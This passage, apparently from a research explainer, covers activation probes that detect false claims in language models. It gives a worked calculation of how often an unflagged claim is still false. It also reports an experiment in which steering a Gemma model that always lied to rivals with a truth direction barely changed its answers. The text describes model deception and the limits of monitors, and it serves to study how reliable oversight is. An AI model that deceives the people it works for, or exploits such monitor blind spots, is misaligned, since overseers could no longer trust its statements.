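A claim can be false even when the probe doesn't flag it, because the model may lack the relevant information, may not have evaluated the claim, or may have wrongly judged it true. Suppose the model wrongly judges half of the 200 false claims in the earlier example to be true, and the probe catches none of these but 95% of the rest. A claim the probe doesn't flag then has a 1.1% chance of being false, compared with 2% before the check.

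The lack of an alarm from a monitor doesn't show that the model sincerely holds the claim either, because a truth signal in the activations may have little influence on what the model does. When Jayabahu added the successful truth direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.
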